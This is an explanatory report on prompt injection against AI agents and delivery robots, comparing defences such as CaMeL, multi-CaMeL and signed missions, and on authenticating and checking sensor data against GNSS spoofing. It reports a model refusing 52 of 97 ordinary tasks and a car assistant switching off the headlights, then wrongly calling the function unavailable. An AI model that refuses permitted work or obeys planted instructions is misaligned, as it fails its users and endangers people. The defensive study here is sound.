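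This assumes that real attacks will resemble the training examples closely enough for the model to generalise. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that defences based on learned behaviour generally offer no hard guarantee.

Training can also make a model overcautious. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 97 ordinary office tasks with no planted text, it refused 52 of them. The setting came from a well-known prompt injection benchmark, and the researchers suspect that the model associated that setting with attacks. If so, it would refuse less often in normal use. The result still shows why a low attack success rate means little without a count of the ordinary tasks completed.

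### Detecting suspicious text

A detector inspects outside text before the agent reads it. Some detectors block a whole document, while others remove only the suspicious part. DataFilter, for example, is a separately trained model that receives the user's request and the outside text, and tries to delete planted instructions while keeping the content needed for the task.

Detectors assume that planted text looks different from legitimate text. Researchers have defeated many filters by adapting their attacks to particular defences. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, and against any product whose maker says it can "stop" prompt injection. Detectors that look for commands also miss plain lies, as Schlichtkrull's example of the false refund shows.

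A detector as capable as the agent's main model makes every request slower and more expensive, according to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*. A smaller one is cheaper but may miss malicious instructions that the main model would follow. A robot can usually wait for a slow check on an email before it sets out, but a slow check on every camera image could delay its reaction to a sign.

False alarms are another problem, because planted text is rare. At Khodayari and Acharya's rate of one web page in 124,000, a detector that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of clean pages would flag about 124 of them for every page that contained planted text. The ratio would be better for a robot that someone was targeting, but its operator would not know in advance when that would happen.

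David C expects attackers will usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs may reveal one before it succeeds.

### How well do the newest models resist?

Developers now publish test results for their models. These results reflect training and often added safeguards such as detectors. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and later covered Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

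| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Using a computer through its screen | 17.8% with one attempt; 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Using a web browser | 31.5% per attempt, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (by August 2026) | Using a web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
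| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87%, calculated from the robustness score |

The two Gray Swan results are the easiest to compare, and they show a clear improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The other rows differ in task and number of attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had a 0% success rate even after 200 attempts, so the setting can matter more than the model. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5, including Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Fable 5.2's system card.

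A result of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. Developers also choose what to test. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, covered only attacks the company already knew about, according to VentureBeat.

These figures can transfer poorly to a robot. Planted text succeeded against GPT-6 Sol in nine of Sun and Zhang's 11 robot-arm tasks. The two tests differ too much for their results to contradict each other, but a robot's developer can't assume that a score from a chatbot or browser test holds for an arm.

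### Can the problem be eliminated?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that a language model will always be open to confusion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

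David C's argument is about whether anyone can guarantee the separation, not how often it fails, so the low attack success rates against 2026 models don't refute it. He advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, mainly through ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

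He also passes on a simple design rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Once the delivery robot's model had read a stranger's note, it could do only what the stranger is allowed to do, which is almost nothing. The robot would be safe but unable to deliver anything. To follow the rule and still make deliveries, it needs one model to read the note and another that keeps the authority to act.

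### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and decides what to do. The reader processes emails and web pages but has no tools, so it can only return an answer. The planner never receives the outside text.

Suppose the pharmacist asks the robot to take a parcel to 12 Mill Lane and to check the customer's email for the colour of the gate. Before anything opens the email, the planner writes a complete plan:

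1. Fetch the customer's latest email.
2. Have the reader extract the gate colour.
3. Drive to 12 Mill Lane.
4. Go through the gate of that colour.
5. Release the parcel.

If the email also contains an order to visit a second address, that order may mislead the reader. But the reader cannot drive the robot or add a sixth step, because ordinary software carries out the list and inserts the reader's answer into step 4.

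This protects the sequence of actions but not always their details. If the pharmacist had asked the robot to deliver to the address in the customer's email, a false address would have sent the robot to the wrong place without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software agents, that isolating the reader may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data used in a correctly chosen action.

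### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a record of each value's origin to the planner-reader split. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its inputs and their labels against a policy written in advance, and allows or refuses the call. A robot's developer could write a policy that lets the driving command accept an address only from the pharmacist.

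Labels also have to survive when the program combines values. Nikolaou and colleagues rank four origins from most to least trusted: values written into the plan itself, the user's input, outside data and the reader's output. A computed value takes the label of its least trusted ingredient:

label(*z*) = max(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₙ))

Here *z* is a value computed from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a higher label means less trust. If the robot's program combined a street name from the pharmacist with a house number that the reader took from an email, the whole address would get the reader's label, and the policy would stop the robot from driving there.

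CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping the agent's actions within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can still affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows. If the plan allows for leaving the parcel with a neighbour when the customer is out, an email falsely saying the customer is out can send the parcel to the neighbour, but not to an address that appears nowhere in the plan.

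The guarantee depends on accurately tracking how outside data affect each value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such designs, shows that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these effects. Suppose a plan is set to leave the parcel at the gate, but changes that setting to wait for a signature if the email asks for one. If the email doesn't ask, the setting may keep its trusted label, even though the email's content decided the outcome. CaMeL also lacks a formal proof that its tracking is complete, as its designers acknowledged.

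Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a robot might drive across town before a policy blocked the final step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible states, and a program called a model checker searches every path through the map for a violation. If the checker finds one, it returns that path so that the planner can repair the plan.

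A developer could use this to require that the robot confirm the recipient before it releases a parcel, on every execution path. Some rejections will be needless, because CaMeLoT simplifies loops and may consider sequences that could never happen. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on office tasks and the work of computer security analysts, not on robots.

In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner works out from the user's request which actions to expect, and further checks compare the agent's actual actions with that list. The system reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% on the InjecAgent benchmark, with few false alarms. However, an unexpected action isn't always malicious, so how well this works depends on how predictable the task is.

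### What an email about a gate can and cannot change

The delivery robot's developer can limit the reader further by fixing the type of its answer. If the gates are red, green, blue or white, the interpreter can accept one of those four words and reject anything else. However long the email is, the rest of the plan then receives at most two bits of information from it (log₂ 4 = 2), which is too little to specify a new destination.

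The same approach gives different results for other values in the plan.

| Value | Permitted source and type | What a dishonest email can do |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | An address from the pharmacist | Nothing, if the tracking works |
| Gate colour | One of four colours, from the email | Send the robot to the wrong gate |
| Wait for a signature | Yes or no, from the email | Cause a delay, up to the plan's time limit |
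| Message on the robot's screen | Any text, from the email | Display false or offensive text |

The second row shows the limit of the whole approach. If the right gate is green but the email says red, the answer passes every check because it has the right type and comes from a permitted source. The robot then leaves the medicine at the wrong gate, perhaps where anyone can take it. Separation stops the robot from obeying orders in the email, but it does not establish whether the email's statements are true. *AuthGuard-R*, which also labels values by origin, defines a label as a record of where a value entered the system, not of whether it is correct.

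A narrower type can reduce the damage, since a false colour does less harm than a false address. But it also excludes useful information that doesn't match one of the four colours, such as a customer's note that the gate is broken and the robot should ring the bell.

### What the separation costs in useful work

Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, measured its protection and drawbacks in October 2026. They used systems in which one agent hands out work to several others, and compared versions without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with their own extension, multi-CaMeL. For the security test, they adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and ran each model on 949 attacked tasks in each version.

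| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The drop in the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Attacks also rarely succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but perhaps partly because it was too weak to carry out the attacker's task. It completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks when no text was planted.

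To measure the loss in performance, the researchers used 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors might reveal an overheating compressor. Adding CaMeL to each agent cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average across all five models, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

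A developer with a strong model could therefore argue that CaMeL gives up more than a tenth of the useful work to stop attacks that rarely succeed. The best reply is that the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, so their low success rate is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's rate of zero as general robustness. CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so a new form of planted text should work no better than an old one. That assurance may be worth the lost work for a robot that could injure someone, but probably not for one that sorts waste paper.

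Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it learns something unexpected. If the customer's email asks for delivery to a locker and the plan has no branch for lockers, the robot has to give up or ask the pharmacist.

In other cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or time period, which the program then used without detecting the error. Even without an attacker, a robot could make the same mistake if it requested the entrance to number 12 from a map service and received the one for number 14.

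CaMeL also requires developers to document the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planner needs this information before it receives any output. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-off job. It may be a larger one for a robot, whose cameras and microphones don't produce structured records.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in those tests, about nine in 4,745 runs, all exploited the handover between agents. One agent correctly treated some text as untrusted, but then included it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the planted text became a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately is not enough to guarantee control-flow integrity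 in a system with two or more agents and any untrusted source.

Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by splitting each request into instructions, which must not depend on the output of any tool, and sealed values, which the second agent's program can use but its planner cannot read. The values keep their labels when they move between agents.

The handover from a robot's planner to its vision-language-action model has the same weakness. Multi-CaMeL's solution would require a movement model that accepts instructions and values separately, but current ones generally take a single instruction with the camera images. Robot teams that share a plan have the same problem, although separate model calls reduced the spread of planted text in the kitchen experiments in *When Prompts Control Robots*.

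Labels can also get lost in a robot's memory. If the robot saves a customer's remark and the planner later reads it as background knowledge, the planner has still read outside text. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers, Chu (2026) argues that a safeguard in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. On this view, the robot still needs to control what its memory passes to the planner, even if it checked the text on arrival.

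### Why a robot is harder to isolate than an email assistant

An email assistant can treat nearly everything in an incoming message as data, because its user is the only person it has to obey. A robot in a public place also has to obey some strangers in some matters. For example, a passer-by should be able to stop it with a warning, but not send it to another address. A simple ranking of sources can't capture this, because a stranger's authority depends on what they are asking for.

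*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends that each piece of information reach the planner with its source, authority, integrity and age, and a list of the actions it may influence. Some of these are hard to establish for a sign. Software can sometimes verify an email's sending address, but a sheet of paper on a door doesn't have one. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, describes the physical world as a channel for prompts.

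A robot's planner is also harder to isolate from outside text. An office agent can often write its plan without seeing the documents, since every email has a sender, a subject and a body. A robot's planner usually needs an image of the room to determine what is possible, and that image may contain writing. Designers could have a separate reader turn each image into a list of objects and positions, but the planner would lose any detail the list left out. A vision-language-action model doesn't write a plan, so there is no obvious point at which to separate planning from reading.

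*AuthGuard-R* lets the planner read outside text but protects the robot's authority to act. The operator signs a mission that fixes the destination, the object, the permitted areas and other limits. Each part of the mission has its own list of sources that may change it, so trusted sensors may update the robot's position but a sign cannot change the destination. A separate program compares each proposed action with the signed mission.

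The planner followed planted text in 109 of 240 trials with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is the closest published test of origin labels on a robot's task, but it used no moving robot or simulator. The perfect score is not very surprising, because a fixed rule that compares destinations will always reject any destination that doesn't match. Whether the labels and the list of permitted actions would stay accurate in a busy building remains untested.

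Strict rules can delay a robot even when the text it reads is genuine. In the paper's example, a hospital robot carrying medicine to nurse station 101 sees a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to station 103. The notice may be genuine, malicious or out of date. If it is genuine, a person would walk to station 103, but the robot cannot take the medicine there until the operator signs a new mission.

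## How can a machine check that its data are genuine?

When a hospital robot finds a notice sending it to another nurse station, it can use authentication to check who wrote the notice. It can also run a plausibility check to see whether the notice fits its other information. Plausibility checks test whether a reading agrees with physics, earlier readings or independent sources.

Neither check proves that a statement is true. If a road authority enters the wrong bridge in its system and signs the closure, every vehicle receives a false report with a valid signature. A nurse's handwritten note about a closed station may be correct even though it has no signature.

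### What a digital signature proves

To sign a message, the sender's software combines it with a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature. If someone changes a single digit of the message, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes. The receiver also has to know who owns the public key. It usually relies on a certificate, in which an organisation it already trusts confirms the owner's identity.

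Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, began a public authentication service for its navigation messages on 24 July 2025. Satellite messages have little spare room, so each satellite sends a short code computed with a secret key and releases the key a little later. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key, then recomputes the code and checks that it matches. By the time an outsider learns the key, it is too late to forge a message with it, provided the receiver's clock is roughly right.

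A valid authentication code shows that a satellite's orbit and clock data came from Galileo, but the receiver's position can still be wrong. The receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's arrival time, which the code does not cover, so a genuine message that arrives late passes the check but gives the wrong distance. OSNMA lets a receiver identify navigation data that fail authentication, but the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

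A second Galileo service will authenticate the signal used to measure distance. It encrypts one component of the signal and supplies users with the data they need to measure distance using that component. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the component on all but three satellites.

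Signed messages are already in everyday use on European roads. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that can check them. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers in outdoor tests in Norway distinguished genuine messages from altered ones, and that many existing receivers need only new software to do this. But Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues say that most self-driving vehicles have older hardware that cannot process the signatures (*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, 2026). Even a suitable receiver helps only if the vehicle's maker turns the check on and decides what the vehicle should do when the check fails.

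### Certificates for vehicle messages

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading to others nearby. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains that in North America, a certificate system gives each enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates. The vehicle signs every message with its current certificate, and receivers verify the signature before acting on the message. The vehicle is harder to track because the certificates carry no permanent identity and it keeps switching between them. A transmitter outside the system cannot produce a message that passes verification, and receivers can use timestamps and expiry dates to detect old messages that someone has recorded and resent.

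A vehicle with valid certificates can still broadcast a false position, perhaps because someone has tampered with its sensors. Chen and colleagues simulated an attack on traffic signals that needed only one such vehicle. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* therefore proposes a separate layer to look for misbehaviour in correctly signed messages. A US Department of Transportation factsheet, *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, also covers misbehaviour detection separately.

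Few vehicles use the system so far. USDOT figures for a Utah project list 2,437 roadside units, including unfinished and planned ones, but only 215 vehicle units, all in buses, snowplows or other fleet vehicles. In Maryland, one certificate account covered just over 80 devices, according to the Maryland CAV Working Group's *2025 CV Workshop* (2025). The EU sets a central policy for these certificates, while 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* argues that North America would benefit from an accepted policy of its own.

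Equipment can also have faults that no attacker caused. When Utah DOT (2026) and its partners tested connected junctions, their tools found places where the junctions did not meet requirements, which a signature would not have revealed.

### Who signs a road closure or a weather report?

Map, traffic and weather services don't appear to have a widely used equivalent. A vehicle can usually verify the provider, but not the person or authority that first reported a closure. A signed record of the reporter, the time of the report and an expiry date would help vehicles detect old reports and forged official ones, but not errors in genuine official data, as in Oxford.

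A provider can also unknowingly collect false data and pass them on. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, warn that when a phone with a false satellite position shares its location, the provider may add the error to the database it uses to locate other phones. Those phones could then receive wrong positions from the genuine provider.

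A machine can sometimes test a report it receives against its own measurements. *Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026) studied vehicle radios that choose a frequency using an unauthenticated rain report. A false report of clear sky may lead the radio to pick a frequency that the rain weakens. The proposed check compares the signal quality the radio measures with the quality expected in the reported weather. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the check caught only 19% of false reports in rain of 10 millimetres an hour. However, the false reports it misses in lighter rain do less harm, because lighter rain weakens the signal less.

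### Testing a reading against a prediction

Suppose the delivery robot's wheel sensors and last trusted position predict that it has travelled 100 metres along a street, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 metres. Its satellite receiver reports 130 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres. The difference is:

*r* = 130 − 100 = 30 metres

Some difference is normal, because both values contain errors. If those errors are independent, their variances add up, so the expected variance of the difference is:

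*S* = 2² + 3² = 13 square metres

The standard test divides the squared difference by this variance:

*r*² ÷ *S* = 900 ÷ 13 ≈ 69.2

The square root of 69.2 is about 8.3, so the two values are about 8.3 standard deviations apart. With a threshold of three standard deviations, or 9 on the squared scale, the robot rejects the satellite reading.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets larger errors through. If the errors in genuine readings follow a normal distribution, they exceed three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time. A robot that checks one reading a second against that threshold would reject a genuine one roughly every six minutes.

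Positions have more than one dimension, so navigation software uses a vector **r** of differences and a matrix **S** of their expected variances and correlations:

**r**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**r** > threshold

The matrix accounts for the fact that a robot may know its position better in one direction than in another. If the expected error is 5 metres along a street and 1 metre across it, a 4-metre difference scores 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64 along the street but 16 across it. With two dimensions and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 9.2, so the robot accepts the difference along the street and rejects the one across it.

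Drone autopilots routinely use this kind of test. PX4, an open-source autopilot, compares each sensor reading with its prediction and sets the limit on the difference in standard deviations. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a similar check that reports a ratio. The autopilot rejects readings with a ratio above 1, and good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight.

A failed test shows that two values disagree, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. If the robot's wheels had slipped on ice, the satellite reading could be correct. The result also depends on accurate estimates of the normal errors. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, cites work suggesting that each phone model may need its own threshold, because phones contain different motion sensors.

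### Errors that build up slowly

Gradual errors are harder to catch because earlier false readings have already shifted the machine's prediction, so each new false reading may differ from it only slightly. A prediction that does not depend on satellites therefore helps. Inertial sensors inside the machine supply one for short periods by measuring its acceleration and rotation, and a false radio signal cannot change those measurements.

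Tests over time can detect many small disagreements in the same direction. If each reading is off by one standard deviation, no single reading looks suspicious. But when the software adds the readings' errors together, random errors partly cancel and a constant error does not. After *n* independent readings, a constant error of one standard deviation stands out by √*n* standard deviations, so 25 readings raise it to five. *Optimal INS Monitor for GNSS Spoofer Tracking Error Detection* (Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan) describes a monitor for aircraft that accumulates differences in this way, and shows how to choose the length of the time window to limit missed detections. But a long window also accumulates any small mistake in the assumed size of normal errors.

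Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, measured how much accumulating evidence improves detection. Their detector compares a vehicle's movement according to satellite data with its movement according to onboard sensors. On one set of recordings, the full detector flagged 84.8% of spoofed readings and raised its first confirmed alarm after 3.5 seconds. Without the accumulated evidence, it flagged 12.0%, missed half the attacks and took 166 seconds to detect the rest.

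### How well the checks work in tests

The results vary more with the test conditions than the headline figures suggest.

| Check | Test data | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position against vehicle motion (Sabir and colleagues) | Held-out recordings from the main dataset | 84.8% of spoofed readings | 0.27% of normal readings |
| The same detector | Second dataset | 95.4% of spoofed readings | 1.3% of normal readings |
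| The same detector | One continuous recording | 83.0% of spoofed readings | 12.7% of normal readings |
| Satellite position against Wi-Fi and mobile-network position (Liu and Papadimitratos) | Simulated driving | 81% to 96% of spoofed positions | 5% to 15% of normal positions |
| The same check | Phones in vehicles during live spoofing | 36% to 54% of spoofed positions | 5% to 15% of normal positions |
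| Lidar position (*D-SLAMSpoof*) | Two validation sequences | 97% of attacks | About 4% of alarms |

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) report the phone results in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*. They tested their method in a Norwegian village, where network positions were sparse and noisy, and it detected false positions at roughly half the rate it did in simulation. Adding inertial sensors raised detection there by up to 32%. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a machine that checks its position every second, because it would flag about 180 genuine positions an hour.

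A detector can flag most false readings and still miss an attack. On their second dataset, Sabir and colleagues flagged more than 95% of spoofed readings, but their detector never confirmed an alarm for one of the four attacks. It confirms an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row, which reduces false alarms but can cause it to miss an attack.

A simpler detector sometimes did better. On the continuous recording, a conventional detector based on a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining predictions and measurements, detected both attacks with no false alarms. Its average delay was 25.5 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the new detector. Two attacks are too few to rank the methods, but either delay matters on the road, because a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a kilometre in 35 seconds.

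Aldeen and colleagues checked manoeuvres instead of distances. Their vision-language model uses camera images and motion data to classify whether a car is turning, stopping or continuing, and software compares the result with the satellite track. The researchers recorded real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, then added false positions to the recordings. The system detected every false turn and every false movement reported while the car was stationary, and was 88% to 93% accurate when the reported position froze. The method is not designed to detect a drift that leaves the apparent manoeuvre unchanged. The researchers also excluded attacks on the camera, so it is unclear whether a planted sign could mislead the model.

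For aircraft, *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) reports simulations at 380 locations. The inertial monitor met its target success rate of 99% for large, sudden jumps in position, but reached only 93% for the hardest gradual errors tested.

Ships can check for spoofing by comparing their positions with those of their neighbours, since one transmitter often shifts the reported positions of many vessels together. But *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) notes that two ships using the same identity number, or messages that arrive late, can create tracks that resemble spoofing, so its method rules out these causes first.

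### When several sources are wrong together

Combining data from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, usually gives a better estimate than any one sensor alone. Fusion is also a defence, but only if the software rejects bad readings before it combines the rest. In the earlier example, the usual method would weight each position by the inverse of its variance and place the robot at 109 metres, with a claimed error of 1.7 metres. If the satellite reading was false, this estimate would be nine metres out, even though its claimed error would be smaller than before the readings were combined.

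Extra sources help most when their errors are independent. If two such sources are each wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong at the same time only 0.01% of the time. If both get their data from the same supplier, they may be wrong together 1% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Two map apps can repeat the same road authority's mistake, and nearby ships can receive the same false satellite signal.

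Satellite time is a less obvious shared dependency, because many systems use it to timestamp camera images, lidar scans and radio messages. If one sensor's clock is wrong by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 108 km/h will place that sensor's data three metres from the correct position. A false time could also make a valid certificate look expired. A separate clock that resists sudden changes would reduce both problems.

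Software sometimes follows the wrong source even when the right information is available. In tests of phone location services, Liu and Papadimitratos found that the combined position stayed near a false satellite position even when the network position disagreed, because the services gave priority to the satellite reading as long as it looked precise. Aircraft can have a similar weakness. According to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025), flight management systems typically rely on GPS first and switch to other sources when it is unavailable. A spoofed receiver still supplies a position, so it may never trigger that switch. The false position can also corrupt the aircraft's inertial system.

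*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that visual methods for drones also need recognisable surroundings. Aldeen and colleagues also cite an earlier attack that misled the fusion software of production autonomous vehicles without setting off its internal checks. More sensors therefore don't guarantee protection, but making several independent sources agree on false data is harder for an attacker than falsifying one.

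### What to do after rejecting a feed

Once a machine flags a feed as untrustworthy, it should stop using the feed's data and, where possible, remove the effect of data it has already used. Liu and Papadimitratos found that conventional filters performed worse partly because false positions had already influenced their predictions.

The machine then needs another way to estimate the missing quantity. A robot without satellites can use dead reckoning, which means calculating its position from its last known position and its movement since. If an inertial sensor has a constant acceleration error *a*, the position error after time *t* is:

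error = ½*at*²

A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Wheel sensors, cameras and maps can slow this growth, but the machine should still widen its stated margin of error as time passes. Honeywell's system widens its margin while it relies on inertial data, and after a long enough attack it can no longer supply a usable position.

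An alarm does not restore the true position. In Liu and Papadimitratos's simulated driving, their combined method reduced the average error during attacks from 30.2 to 2.9 metres. In the live phone tests, the average fell only from 370.5 to 260.6 metres, largely because network positions were missing for long stretches. The median fell from 169.9 to 35.6 metres. An error of 35 metres might be tolerable for a phone user, but it could put a delivery robot in the wrong street.

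Designers also have to decide how long the rejection should last. PX4 offers two settings. The default is meant for conditions where satellite positioning is generally reliable. If the drone has no other source of position, the software can eventually reset its estimate to the reading it has been rejecting. This corrects an estimate that has drifted, but it is dangerous if the satellite data are false. The other setting is meant for conditions where satellite positioning may be lost indefinitely, and it avoids a reset while other position or velocity data remain. With either setting, the software cannot detect false data when the drone starts up, because it has no earlier position to compare them with. The operator has to notice the error on the map and enter the right position by hand.

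A machine should attempt less when its position is less certain. The survey of drone traffic recommends research into flight controls that reduce autonomy or change the mission when spoofing is suspected. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) simulated air traffic with a controller that did not act aggressively on doubtful positions. On average, it produced 8,478 fewer cases in which a path was wrongly classed as clear, and 9,738 fewer false conflicts, than another controller. The cautious controller also received direct messages from other aircraft, so caution may not explain the whole improvement.

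The right response depends on which feed is in doubt. Without a reliable satellite position, the delivery robot could continue slowly along a pavement it can see, but should not rely on the map to choose a crossing. It can check a doubtful road closure by asking a second provider or approaching to look, and a doubtful gate colour in an email by calling the pharmacist.

The robot also needs a rule for when to trust the feed again, because a receiver may still hold false data after spoofing ends. It could wait until the position it gets from satellites has matched, for some time, one estimated without any satellite data, such as from a building its camera recognises.

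## What can keep a wrong decision from becoming a harmful movement?

If a planted delivery note changes a robot's plan and no data check catches it, barriers between the plan and the motors can still prevent a harmful movement. Some limit what the planner can reach, some check each action, and fixed limits on speed and force reduce the damage if the others fail. Most of these barriers are much better at preventing collisions than at stopping the robot from travelling safely to the wrong house.

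### Separate networks and one-way links

Factories, power stations and large buildings use operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. If these computers are on a separate network, an AI agent on the office network that reads a malicious email has no route to a pump or a door.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes how AI fits into this arrangement. Predictive models typically run close to the equipment, while language models typically run on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI has no standing access to that network.

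A data diode is hardware that lets data through in only one direction. According to NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, nobody can accidentally make it two-way by changing a setting. The guidance also warns that a diode ensures only the direction of the data flow. A diode that points inwards would therefore still let in a false report of a road closure.

Links that only send data out suit machines that only need to report. In CISA's example, a program reads data from an industrial generator and predicts when it will need maintenance, which staff then arrange. A delivery robot also needs incoming data. Cutting it off from its map service would block false reports, but the robot would also miss new road closures and could drive into them.

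A compromise is to restrict the form of incoming data, as with the four gate colours. NCSC recommends checking data at the boundary against a schema, which defines the permitted structure and values. A robot's schema might accept a road closure only as a road number, a start time and an end time, though a false closure in that format would still pass the check.

Network separation also leaves the machine's sensors exposed. NCSC points out that an unsecured radio link is part of a network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagram. By the same reasoning, a robot's satellite receiver, camera and microphone are entry points that no firewall covers.

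### Narrow permissions and protected settings

The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access it needs. A car crash in China showed what can happen when a voice assistant has more access than it needs. At 1 a.m. on 25 February 2026, a driver on a dark highway asked the assistant in a Lynk & Co Z20 to turn off the reading lights. It turned off all the lights, including the headlights, according to CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026). When the driver told it to turn them back on, it replied that the function was temporarily unavailable. The car, which had no headlight stalk, hit a guardrail, but nobody died.

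Lynk & Co then stopped the assistant from turning off the headlights while the car is moving. The crash was an accident, but the restriction would also block an attacker's planted instruction, because it applies whatever the reason for the command. It barely inconveniences drivers, since few need to turn off their headlights at speed.

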